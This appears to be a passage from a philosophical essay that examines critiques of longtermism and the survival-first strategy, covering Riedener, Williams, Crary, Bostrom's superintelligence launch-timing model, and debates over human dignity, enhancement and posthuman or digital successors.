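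He then imagines descendants who can sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", performances in which someone moves magnets around the audience. We would probably find a concert funny, and if we worked to bring about more schmusic, we would be promoting something whose value we could not appreciate. Our actual position is worse, because we don't know that our descendants will enjoy schmusic. We can only hope that their lives will contain whatever turns out to be good for them. Someone who gives to Oxfam doesn't know exactly whom the money will help, but does know what sort of thing makes those people's lives go well.

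One might answer that schmusic would still be art, which we do appreciate. Riedener replies that someone who finds Schoenberg's music unnerving but campaigns for it because she loves Frida Kahlo's paintings is also being inauthentic.

The comparison with Leah seems unfair in one respect, since she pretends to her pupils, while a donor who simply hopes that future lives will go well isn't pretending. It also isn't clear that we must appreciate a good to provide it authentically. A father deaf from birth may pay for his daughter's violin lessons because he loves her. Riedener could reply that the father cares about a particular girl, and that we cannot care in that way about anyone who will live in a million years. But that would make authenticity depend on a relationship that we also lack with most living strangers.

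### Egan, Djamila and what gives a life meaning

Riedener's other argument is about meaning. In one example, Egan donates sperm to a clinic in Buenos Aires, and Djamila uses it to conceive Imani. Djamila raises Imani alone with great care, supporting her love of the accordion and helping her through crises with friends. Fifty years later Imani finds Egan, who is delighted and says that her happy life gives his life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's.

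Egan seems to be wrong, and Riedener tries to explain why. Imani's life is a consequence of what both parents did, and Egan could have known from the clinic's records that a child of his would probably do well. So neither actual nor expected consequences explain the difference between them. The size of Egan's causal influence doesn't explain it either. Suppose he once hailed a taxi that would otherwise have run Imani over, and caused the pub quarrel at which her future husband's parents met. He would have shaped her life deeply, but by accident.

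Riedener concludes that doing good adds meaning to a person's life to the extent that the good manifests the person, that is, expresses their values, talents or character. When a dropped vase shatters, the shattering manifests the vase's fragility, but if someone finds a lost bracelet while picking up the pieces, that discovery does not. Imani's virtues and friendships manifest Djamila's devotion much more than they manifest anything about Egan.

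People who pay for AI safety research today are in Egan's position, or a worse one. If they help make it possible for someone to live a marvellous life in a million years, they will have contributed almost nothing to what makes that life marvellous, and countless other causes will have intervened. Riedener compares them with a Neanderthal whose life supposedly gained as much meaning from our enjoyment of classical music as from raising her own children.

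This argument is more convincing about goods we create than about dangers we remove. Someone who helped eradicate smallpox can reasonably see every later childhood free of the disease as what she was working for, however little she knows about those children. The survival-first strategy is mostly about removing dangers. It is also a strategy for societies, while Riedener's argument concerns what makes a person's life meaningful. The argument therefore applies more naturally to the citizens who pay for the policy than to their governments, though each citizen contributes very little to the policy, just as each contributes very little to the defence of Ukraine.

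### How far Riedener's argument goes

Even if we may care less about people in the far future, a fixed discount won't be enough to give living people priority. If each future person counts a hundred thousand times less than one of us, a quadrillion of them still count as much as ten billion living people. Riedener therefore holds that the living sometimes take priority however many future people are at stake. He admits that they can't always do so, and that it is hard to say when they do.

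Riedener illustrates the point with Kaya, a gifted Eritrean politician who has committed herself to improving her country's schools. If she based decisions about her job, her evenings and her promises on the far future, and considered the schools only to break ties, she would lose touch with nearly everything whose value she could appreciate or directly affect. Riedener thinks that she cannot be morally required to live this way, and that she has most reason not to. He denies that choosing the schools would be self-indulgent, since Kaya can do so out of concern for Eritrean children.

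Riedener qualifies his conclusion by accepting that a person can do a good deal for the far future without losing authenticity or meaning, and he thinks we should spend much more on it than we do. He also accepts that if we could directly save quadrillions of our contemporaries, we would have to give up almost anything to do it. He allows that we might authentically care about the flourishing of humanity as a species, as Frick does, but he sees no reason why that value should outweigh everything nearer to us once we set aside the number of people involved.

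Longtermists can avoid the argument's conclusion by rejecting either assumption. They can hold that only pleasure makes a life good, in which case, as Riedener concedes, we can care about future pleasure without knowing what will cause it. Or they can keep the objective list and hold that its main items will last. The people who painted caves would have understood wanting to see a friend, even if a video call would have baffled them. Riedener answers that small changes in our capacities can alter what is good for us, and that our way of life is very unlikely to survive for hundreds of thousands of years. A humanist who believes in a lasting human nature can hardly agree with him, and so has to treat the argument as a reason to care less about posthumans, not about future people in general.

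The worry about alienation can also be restated without either assumption. To treat all times alike, we have to view the world from nowhere in particular and set aside the attachments through which we learned to care about anyone. Such a morality may leave us not knowing where to begin or why its demands should matter to us. This version is harder for a longtermist to answer, but it would also count against a duty to help famine victims on another continent, which likewise requires us to look past our attachments. A person can also have a duty without feeling moved by it.

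### Williams on integrity

Bernard Williams made the best-known complaint of this kind against utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). He describes George, a newly qualified chemist who cannot find work and whose family is suffering as a result. Someone offers George a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will go to a man whose research will lead to more dangerous ones.

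A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because his family and the world would be better off. A survival-first strategist who thought these weapons might one day kill everyone would give him the same advice. People who fear a technology face much the same choice when they consider trying to slow it down by joining a laboratory that builds it.

Williams thinks George may refuse the job. People need projects other than maximising happiness, or there would be nothing for the maximiser to promote, and some of these projects are commitments around which a person has built a life. The utilitarian counts George's commitment as one source of satisfaction among many and tells him to drop it when keeping it would lower the total. Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity", meaning that George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions. His objection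 is not that George would be miserable in the job, since a utilitarian could add that misery to the sum.

Williams does not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other case, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, will kill one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. He objects to the idea that we can reach this answer just by comparing the totals, as though it made no difference whether Jim or someone else does the killing.

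Unlike Riedener, Williams has no general reason for favouring the present. His examples of causes people may be committed to include the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A scientist who has devoted her life to preventing pandemics could make George's complaint if she were told, on the basis of a calculation, to become a banker and give her salary to malaria charities. Williams asks how much it matters that the people at risk are actual and present rather than hypothetical or future, but he leaves the question open. He is more definite about viewing the world from the standpoint of eternity, writing that "for most human purposes that is not a good species to view it under".

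### Crary on what the abstract view misses

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with one's money and time. Defenders of effective altruism often take Williams to be recommending that we protect our own moral purity even when that means doing wrong. Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, thinks this reading misses the more serious problem. Following the philosophers Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot, she holds that values are part of the social world but that only people with a developed sensibility can recognise them. Acting rightly means responding justly to one's circumstances, which sometimes requires promoting people's welfare and sometimes requires giving them what they are owed. Someone who tries to judge from no point of view loses the ability to tell which response is right.

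Crary applies this to longtermism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She argues that we cannot understand a racial injustice without knowing the history of the institutions that sustain it, and that an abstract account of an action's effects on people's lifetime welfare leaves this history out. She also thinks that focusing on extinction distracts from present suffering, a complaint close to Émile Torres's charge that longtermism trivialises past atrocities. Her main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill rank it below engineered diseases and AI because it is less likely to kill everyone, though it is already killing and displacing people, many of them from groups with long histories of mistreatment. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive even fifteen degrees of warming, and Crary finds it chilling that he thinks this worth working out.

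Crary is persuasive about what it takes to notice an injustice, but a planner can take an injustice into account once people who know the history have explained it, and seeing why an asteroid impact would be bad takes no special sensibility. Sensibilities can also be badly trained. Many slaveholders thought they saw their circumstances clearly, and an abstract demand to count everyone equally was one way to show that they did not. The charge about attention is partly empirical, and settling it would take evidence of how donors and governments would otherwise have spent their money and effort. Crary's strongest point here is about consistency. Ord thinks environmental damage could cause political instability and so make other catastrophes more likely, which gives someone who puts survival first a reason to treat it as urgent.

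### The reply from modest longtermism

Longtermists can answer most of these critics by retreating to the weaker view, as MacAskill does in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Someone who holds that view can still run a school in Eritrea or keep a promise, even if future generations lose something by it. Riedener says his arguments are probably compatible with the weaker view. Crary rejects the compromise because she objects to longtermism's abstract method as well as to the priority it gives the future.

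The stronger view leaves less room for personal commitments, because it covers career choices, and George is making one. He could object that giving up what his life is about is a greater sacrifice than the comparatively minor one Greaves and MacAskill require. But if they accept this, many other people with settled vocations can make the same objection, and strong longtermism will apply to far fewer people.

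Modest longtermism also gives up the claim that survival comes first. A government that treats preventing extinction as one key priority among several still has to decide how much to spend on hospitals and on asteroid defence, and it can no longer settle the matter by citing the number of future lives.

### Whether favouring the living means caution

People who put the living first may have reason to accept a dangerous technology, because everyone now alive is going to die, and an invention that might kill them early might also let them live much longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when we should launch an AI far more capable than any human if only the interests of existing people count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

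His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

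Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research continues. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile only if that year's research lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than an average person's chance of dying of something else that year. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, then by his formula the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. That would take eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and about nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. These waits are far shorter than the millions of years he was ready to accept when he counted future generations.

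In his more elaborate models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers will learn most about its safety once they have the system to test. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and lists many ways an attempted pause could go wrong.

Living people also have conflicting interests. The formula implies that a person with five years left should accept a launch at a risk of about 65 per cent, while a person with sixty years left should wait until the risk falls to about 13 per cent. Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from haste, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait further. Critics who object that the survival-first strategy neglects present misery therefore face a problem, because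 their concern can favour an earlier, riskier launch. They can reply that there are ways to help poor people without risking their lives.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the existing-people view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He adds that people love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström points out that this reply covers only concern for people now alive and leaves out future generations. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of annihilation in exchange for a thousand years of life.

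If Scheffler is right, the omission matters even to someone who counts only the living, because much of what living people value depends on others coming after them. A launch that killed everyone would destroy their hopes for the future as well as shorten their lives. But a person who cares mainly about staying alive, or about keeping a dying child alive, could still prefer Bostrom's gamble. Jonas's ban on gambling doesn't settle the matter either, because people disagree about whether a cure for ageing would avert a supreme evil or only achieve a supreme good.

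## Human dignity and the aim of a posthuman future

Bostrom's gamble on superintelligence is attractive largely because of what people might become if it succeeded. Someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would already be on the way to being posthuman, that is, having capacities far beyond those of any present human. The same hope lies behind the third premise of the survival-first strategy, that what matters is intelligent life and its potential, in any form. Many humanists who would gladly help prevent a plague or nuclear war reject this premise because they don't think humanity has failed if it stays human.

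### What counts as lost potential

When Bostrom first sorted existential risks into four classes, in 2002, he defined three of them by reference to "posthumanity". In a "crunch", the forerunner of what he later called permanent stagnation, human life goes on but humanity loses the chance to become posthuman. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives but is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value. The fourth class, a "bang", is sudden extinction. In 2013 he wrote of technological maturity instead, which sounds less provocative, but a civilisation with almost complete control over nature could also remake its own members.

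The definition of existential risk can reverse a practical decision. Suppose a treaty would permanently ban superintelligence and heritable changes to human nature, and would cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. Suppose also that, without the treaty, there is a 20 per cent chance that humanity survives but suffers one of the other kinds of existential catastrophe Bostrom describes.

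| | Extinction | Survival with lost potential | No existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Permanent treaty | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Someone who only wants to prevent extinction should sign the treaty, but maxipok implies that we should not, assuming the treaty keeps humanity from ever reaching maturity. A humanist could accept every figure in the table and still regard most of that 95 per cent as a good future.

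The Effective Altruism Forum post *existential risk is badly named* separates "extinction risks" from "stagnation risks". Most ethical views give us reason to prevent extinction. How much we should worry about stagnation depends on which developments we think desirable, and how desirable. Even Bostrom's category of "bangs", or sudden extinctions, depends on a value judgement, though a less controversial one. He says that if it were better not to exist, a collective decision to stop having children would not count as an existential disaster.

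A defender can reply that "desirable" leaves open what is worth having. If the humanists are right about that, humanity's potential is its potential for a good human life. Bostrom's first account of a terminal harm suggests this reading, since he says that the victims lose much of their potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". By that test, people who hope to farm, raise children and die at eighty lose nothing in a crunch. But the definition stops being neutral once he equates potential with posthumanity or technological maturity.

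Bostrom's later work offers a better defence, which is that we may be badly mistaken about what is valuable and so should keep our options open until we understand more. This is a good reason not to sign an irrevocable treaty, but it doesn't make staying human a catastrophe. Later generations might fully understand the posthuman option and still turn it down.

Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, makes a similar complaint using critical theory. He argues that the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" places everyone under one supposedly universal purpose and leaves out how people actually live. Following Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, he thinks faith in progress has become the kind of myth the Enlightenment set out to replace. He imagines an asteroid six months from impact and a few spacecraft that could carry colonists away, and expects the rich and well connected to take most of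 the seats. He is probably right, but this supports allocating the seats fairly rather than cancelling the launch. Højme also attributes to Parfit the view that extinction is infinitely worse than losing nearly everybody, when Parfit said only that the difference was very much greater. His question about who decides what humanity is for is harder to answer, and larger population estimates don't help answer it.

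### Kass on what nature gives us

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, explains why someone might want to turn the option down. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, a lecture printed in The New Atlantis in 2003, he begins with the usual objections to enhancement. Muscle-building drugs may damage the heart, the rich may get them first, and athletes may feel forced to take them once their rivals do. Kass takes these objections seriously but thinks they miss what really disturbs us. If a technology is dehumanising, it makes little sense to complain that the poor will not get their share.

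He also thinks the line between treating disease and enhancing healthy people is too blurred to be much help. Doctors may give growth hormone to a child with a genetic disorder, but perhaps not to one who is merely short and unhappy about it. If they treated all short children, the average height would rise, and children of the old average height could ask for the hormone too.

Kass also rejects the idea that we should leave nature alone simply because it is natural. The philosopher Michael Sandel had argued that we should appreciate our abilities as gifts and not try to remake everything to suit our desires. Kass agrees with this attitude but points out that nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease, so we need more than gratitude to decide which gifts to refuse. We can take guidance from nature only if some of what it gives us is good in itself. Kass suggests that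 procreation, the rhythm of growing up and growing old, and erotic longing may be. He thinks that turning a man into something more than a man might dehumanise him, as turning him into a cockroach would.

Kass is also concerned with how people acquire their good qualities. Someone who confronts a fear can understand how doing so helps her cope with it. A drug that removed the fear would change her without her taking part, and it would not make her brave. He allows exceptions, such as a drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand, because the drug is not the source of the surgeon's skill.

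Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, finds it astonishing that Kass still treats the natural as a guide to what is right. He lists cancer, malaria and dementia among the gifts we wisely refuse, and adds that human nature includes a susceptibility to rape and genocide. But Kass makes the point about malaria himself, in the same lecture Bostrom quotes. Kass claims that certain natural goods are worth keeping, so a reply needs to argue that those goods are less valuable than he thinks, or that they would survive enhancement. Two people who lived for a thousand years could presumably still fall in love, though it is less clear what would remain of childhood and old age.

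Bostrom has a stronger reply to Kass's forecasts. In a 2002 book, Kass wrote that mastery over human nature would almost certainly end in mediocrity and drug-induced contentment, with man as "a contented cow", and he pointed readers to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that the people in the novel are not posthuman. Their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them in mind and character, and discourage them from thinking for themselves. The novel is therefore a warning against letting a government decide what people will be like, which Bostrom wants to leave to individuals and parents.

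### Fukuyama and equal standing

Francis Fukuyama is more worried about equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argues that every human being has the same moral standing because of an essential human quality, which he calls Factor X. He thinks it consists of reason, language, emotion and other capacities working together in a whole human being, and is not any one of them alone. If we change some people's natures enough, we may no longer be able to say what everyone shares, and those with fewer abilities may lose their claim to equal treatment.

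Bostrom reads Fukuyama as treating moral recognition as fixed in supply, so that giving more to posthumans would leave less for infants or people with mental disabilities. But Western societies have extended full standing to men without property, to women and to people who are not white without withdrawing it from anyone else, and Bostrom thinks they could do the same for posthumans.

However, Fukuyama's concern is partly about power, and the wider recognition of rights doesn't remove it. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi put this concern more starkly. They feared that a new species would regard ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary people would attack first, and they wanted the law to treat heritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. This is itself an argument from existential risk, though they wanted to protect the human species as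 it is now.

Bostrom replies that there would probably be a continuum of differently enhanced people, not two separate species, and that societies already keep the peace among people of very unequal abilities. The tallest 90 per cent, for example, could in principle gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, and they don't. However, tall people are not strong enough to stop the police from arresting them. Laws work partly because nobody is powerful enough to defy everyone else. A group of posthumans might be, and showing that they would have dignity doesn't show that they would respect ours. Bostrom accepts this danger in the extreme case of a being that could take over the planet, and says that its creator would have to make sure it had humane inclinations.

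### Whether enhancement could increase dignity

In the 2005 paper, Bostrom separates dignity as moral status (an inalienable right to a basic level of respect) from dignity as excellence or worthiness. He thinks posthumans could have both. In his view, moral status depends on what a being is and could become, not on its origin. We might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, since we fly, read and live three times as long, yet we have not lost our moral status. A Kantian has to agree, but a critic who bases dignity on human nature can still object, and Bostrom does little to show that this critic is wrong.

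In *Dignity and Enhancement*, Bostrom (2008) develops the idea of excellence under the name "dignity as a quality". He takes his description from the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who found this quality in composure, a certain distance from things, and a calm power to stand firm against the world. It inspires something like reverence, and Kolnai saw it in elephants and the high plains of Castile as well as in people.

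Some enhancements would plainly increase dignity. Better self-control or concentration, for example, would make most of us more composed. Others might reduce it, such as a much greater sensitivity to other people's pain, although Bostrom thinks a person with a firm sense of purpose, such as Jesus, could bear even that with dignity. A person's motive also matters. Someone who takes a memory drug because of a slick advertisement acts without dignity, even if her sharper mind later helps her see through advertisements. The same is true of someone who refuses the drug out of laziness or prejudice.

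Bostrom then considers whether we can take credit for calmness that comes from a pill. He compares a naturally calm person, a person who became calm through long spiritual effort, and a person who takes Paxil, an antidepressant. The spiritual effort may earn additional dignity. But he thinks that if the patient has chosen the drug carefully and its effects fit her other values, her calmness may be more truly her own than that of someone born calm.

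This partly answers Kass but leaves out part of his objection. Kass says that choosing to take a drug doesn't make us the agents of the change it produces, any more than choosing to drink makes us the agents of our drunkenness. A reasonable compromise would be to judge by what the person does afterwards. For example, a man who takes a drug for anxiety and then learns to speak in public has done the learning himself.

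Bostrom ends by imagining a "Plastic World", whose superintelligent inhabitants can give themselves any body or state of mind and reshape their surroundings at will. With disease and poverty gone, they can attend to what he calls quiet values, such as the beauty of an old forest or the dignity of a melting snowman. He suggests they would preserve their dignity by accepting limits on what they do, and calls this a dignity of the strong.

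### Rubin's answer from Kolnai

Charles Rubin replied in the same volume with *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), which The New Atlantis republished. He argues that Kolnai would have been appalled by Plastic World. Kolnai distrusted utopias and thought it more important to be able to endure what we get, without necessarily approving of it or coming to like it, than to get what we like. Kolnai saw the core of "Un-Dignity" as the refusal to bear the tension between how things are and how they ought to be. According to Rubin, people who meet no limits except those they have chosen cannot have dignity in this sense.

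Rubin also doubts that the powerful would restrain themselves. George Orwell mocked H. G. Wells for imagining the men of a mechanised future as magnificent athletes, arguing that machines would be more likely to produce "little fat men". Rubin similarly expects dignity to become a rare hobby in Plastic World, perhaps something to watch in "dignity games". Kings who showed mercy in the past often had to fear God, or what their enemies might do tomorrow, but he sees no comparable pressure on beings who can do almost anything.

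Rubin is not always fair to Bostrom. He says that Bostrom's posthumans will be perfect Bayesian rationalists, who revise their beliefs by a fixed rule and have no convictions. Bostrom mentions such a person while discussing modern culture, and worries that she has surrendered some of her autonomy to an algorithm. Bostrom also quotes Kolnai's sentence on the core of Un-Dignity, and adds in a note that Kolnai did not mean to condemn sustained efforts at reform. He denies that the inhabitants of Plastic World would be free of unchosen limits, since they could still want love or admiration from others who refused to give it.

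Rubin could use that example himself. A rejected lover in Plastic World could erase the longing in an instant, or decide to enjoy being alone. Kolnai admired enduring something without growing to like it, and this lover would never have to do that. He could keep his grief, but his endurance would be voluntary, since he could switch the grief off whenever it became too much. Rubin therefore seems right that this kind of dignity doesn't simply grow with power, because it needs some situations that we cannot escape.

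It is unclear how much this counts against a posthuman future. A woman in severe pain from cancer may bear it with great dignity, but no decent doctor would withhold morphine so that she could show it. Bostrom says that dignity as a quality is only one virtue among several, and that other gains can make up for losing some of it. Rubin's argument also concerns dignity as a quality, not the inviolable worth that would make it wrong to kill a posthuman even if she had never endured anything and was silly and shallow.

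### The charge that dignity is an empty word

Some bioethicists would prefer to drop the word "dignity". Ruth Macklin argued in "Dignity Is a Useless Concept", a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that in medical ethics it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. In "The Stupidity of Dignity", Steven Pinker attacked the President's Council volume that contained Bostrom's and Rubin's essays. He wrote that romantics, conservatives and egalitarians feel uneasy about altering minds and bodies, for different reasons, and that the Council used "dignity" as a heading for discussing that unease. He added that people readily give up dignity for other benefits, as patients do when they agree to a colonoscopy, and that governments have used the word to justify repression.

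Even people who use the word "dignity" concede that it can be vague. Reason's *On Human Dignity* quotes Kass admitting that discussions of the subject "are, alas, not generally known for their concreteness". Bostrom compares dignity to a successful politician, vague enough for every constituency to support. He reports that the term appeared in about four national constitutions between 1900 and 1945 and in more than 37 between 1945 and 1997, and that both sides of the euthanasia debate appeal to it.

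First Things' *Dignity and Our Biotechnological Future* replies to Pinker that we cannot use our freedom well unless we measure people by something higher than their productivity. That may be true, but Macklin could accept it and call the higher standard respect for persons. A better answer is to find cases in which respecting autonomy is not enough. Suppose nurses leave a man with advanced dementia lying naked in a busy corridor. He makes no choices for them to override and may not be distressed, yet they treat him with contempt. Macklin could say that respect for persons covers him too, but then it must mean more than respect for their choices, and we still need a word for what the nurses failed to respect.

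A French case shows both what the concept of dignity adds and why Pinker distrusts it. In 1995 France's highest administrative court relied on human dignity to let a town ban "dwarf-tossing", an entertainment in which customers threw a man of short stature onto a mattress. The performer, Manuel Wackenheim, had consented and wanted to keep his job. If dignity meant only autonomy, the court would have had to side with him, so dignity must have meant something more here. It is much less clear whether it should have outweighed his choice.

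Distinguishing the senses of dignity removes much of the confusion. A patient who has a colonoscopy gives up some composure but none of her inviolable worth, so Pinker's example doesn't show that people trade away dignity in Kant's sense. But his criticism does apply to writers who start from the inviolable worth that everyone respects and conclude that mood-brightening drugs should be prohibited. They need a further argument about human nature to support that conclusion.

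### Lewis on power over later generations

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis made an argument that does not depend on a theory of dignity. He thought that what we call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others, with nature as the instrument. Contraception, for instance, gives the living power over who will come after them. Every generation shapes the next to some extent, and the next can resist by changing what it inherits. But if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later people would be subject to its choices. It might leave them wonderful machines, but it would already have decided how they would use them.

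Lewis then argues that if the makers regard traditional morality as one more thing to redesign, they cannot appeal to it when they decide what to design. They are left, he says, with their own impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and chance. Kass restates Lewis's conclusion that nature ends up mastering man. Lewis's last step depends on his belief that we cannot stand outside traditional morality and still have good reasons for what we do. A utilitarian or a Kantian would deny that.

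Parents also choose for children who cannot consent, so ordinary upbringing is a good test of Lewis's argument. He contrasts adult birds that teach their young to fly with a poultry-keeper who raises young birds for purposes of his own. Good parents try to follow the way of life they pass on, and they answer to the same standards as the child. On this view, designers must accept the same standards as the people they design, whether or not they alter genes. Parents who removed a gene for a painful disease would meet this condition, but a state that used only schools and propaganda to make its citizens docile would not.

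Bostrom discusses a similar passage in which Jonas calls the result of such planning "the future bondage of the living to the dead". He replies that our descendants will have better technology than we do, so they can undo our changes if they would prefer to be less intelligent or less healthy. This reply works for height or memory but less well for character, because people we had designed to be obedient and contented might never want to change. The danger that Lewis describes is therefore greatest when designers choose what later people will want.

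Lewis's argument also counts against some policies that humanists might favour. A treaty that permanently banned enhancement would let one generation decide what all later people may become, though it would leave their desires alone. The argument gives us a reason to avoid irrevocable decisions either to change human nature or to preserve it, and so to prefer a ban that later generations could repeal.

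### Habermas on the designed person

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and social theorist, makes a narrower claim in *The Future of Human Nature*. He argues that a free society depends on people seeing their lives as their own to direct and one another as equals. Children outgrow their dependence on their parents, and an adolescent can argue with her parents about how they raised her, reject some of it and understand the rest differently. But if they chose her genes for a purpose, she could never reply to that decision, and she could never make a similar one about them.

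Habermas allows genetic treatment of serious disease, because we can assume almost anyone would agree to it. He objects to choices that express the parents' own idea of a good life. He also suggests that people who know their parents made such choices for them might feel less free.

Bostrom answers that a woman whose parents selected her genes has as much choice as if chance had selected them, and perhaps more if the changes made her healthier or more talented. This is a convincing reply about the number of options open to her, but Habermas is also concerned with her relation to other people. A young man who is short by chance has nobody to resent for it. If his father had chosen his height to make him a jockey, he would be no shorter, but he could reasonably feel that his father had used him.

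The psychological part of Habermas's claim is weaker. Bostrom recalls that in the 1970s people predicted severe psychological damage to children who learned they had been conceived in a laboratory, and that this turned out to be entirely false. He also argues that if playing Mozart to pregnant women improved their children's musical talent, nobody would ban it on the grounds that a violinist might one day feel "programmed".

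Upbringing is harder to distinguish from genetic design than Habermas suggests. We can't reason away our first language, or the effects of being neglected before we could talk. László Polgár, a Hungarian educator, planned before his daughters were born to raise them as prodigies, and taught them chess from early childhood. All three became leading players. A girl with genes for perfect pitch can decline to take up music, so genes for a talent may leave her freer than ten years of compulsory practice would.

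So the contrast between genes and upbringing does not mark the boundary that Habermas needs. A better test is whether the child can later refuse the parents' plan. Genes for a strong immune system pass this test. Genes that made a daughter eager to please her parents would be worse than almost any normal upbringing, because they would weaken her ability to object. Strict training can also fail the test, which seems right.

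### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the limits of human nature

The most prominent recent statement against the posthuman ideal is a papal encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). According to the Vatican's announcement, Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to industrial capitalism and the condition of workers. Leo XIV echoes that encyclical by opening with the "res novae", or new things, of our own time. His introduction moves from two biblical images to building for the common good, and then to "Remaining human". The first chapter traces Catholic social teaching from Leo XIII onwards and presents it as a shared discernment in which the word of God is in dialogue with the human sciences.

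The encyclical opposes the idea of progress held by transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. It also opposes "posthumanism", which can mean the hope for what would come after us, though some philosophers use the word for the view that we should stop treating the human being as a special category. Leo XIV rejects successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, but he also rejects the idea that humanity should be surpassed. People could surpass humanity by changing themselves, without anyone dying or being replaced by a machine.

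A secular reader can accept many of the objections to replacing people. A Kantian or a contractualist would condemn the successors for taking power by killing or disinheriting the living. Someone who doesn't believe that humans are made in the image of God can also see the danger in a culture that treats old age, disability and dependence as defects, since people with those limits may come to seem defective themselves.

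Without religion, it is harder to explain why humanity must not be surpassed. If God made human beings in his own image and gave them their nature for a purpose, we have a reason not to exchange that nature for one of our own design. If nobody gave us our nature, calling it a "gift" is a metaphor. In the passage that Kass discusses, Sandel says that appreciating life as a gift is partly a religious attitude but that its appeal reaches beyond religion. Kass's answer applies here too, since we can't determine from gratitude alone which limits to keep. Jonas tried to protect the essence of humanity as well as its existence without relying on revelation, but he needed his own metaphysics to do it.

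Christians hope for the resurrection of the body and a life without death or suffering, which in some respects is more than most transhumanists promise. They disagree with transhumanists largely about whether people can achieve such a life for themselves or must receive it from God. A secular humanist has no such hope, so she has a stronger motive for trying to delay death by technology. To reject that aim, she would need an argument like Kass's, that a finite life contains goods that a much longer one would lack.

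## Whether it matters that the future is human

Leo XIV rejects replacing humanity as well as surpassing it, which contradicts the strategy's third premise. That premise places value on "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes any thinking machine that people build on Earth. Suppose people gradually stop having children, without force or deception, while conscious machines take over their work, thrive and reach technological maturity. When the last human dies, Earth-originating intelligent life has not died out, stagnated or wasted its potential, so no existential catastrophe has occurred by Bostrom's definition.

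Bostrom counts a rich world of machines that feel nothing as a catastrophe, and presumably he would say the same of conscious machines that spent the universe's resources on something worthless. So the premise makes our disappearance irrelevant only when the successors are good enough.

Whether it matters that the future is human can change a decision. One plan might keep humanity going but carry a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, while another carries a 9 per cent risk but, if it works, leads to flourishing machines and no people. Under Maxipok, the second plan is better because its risk is lower. Someone who wants humanity to survive would count the second plan as a failure even if it led to flourishing machines.

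Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recalls in his essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that people at Bostrom's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to intelligent life of any kind, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans.

There is a good argument for part of what Bostrom assumes, that similar suffering counts equally in any species. If someone tortured a conscious machine, it would be no excuse that the victim wasn't human. But we can accept this and still care whether our own species continues, just as parents can believe that the neighbours' children matter as much as theirs and still care which family survives.

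### Minds that benefit more than we do

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers what we would owe to conscious machines that gained far more from resources than we do. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which enjoys whatever we give it so much that utilitarians ought to sacrifice everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom find that name offensive and instead use "super-beneficiary" for a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more than ours because it has a higher moral status. Most of their argument requires only that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries with at least the moral status of a human being.

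Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being from the same resources than humans do. For example, a digital mind can reproduce as fast as its owners can supply hardware, and it needs no housing or clean air. In one of the paper's illustrations, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month runs ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If those minds also think thousands of times faster than we do, each of them has thousands of years of experience in a calendar year.

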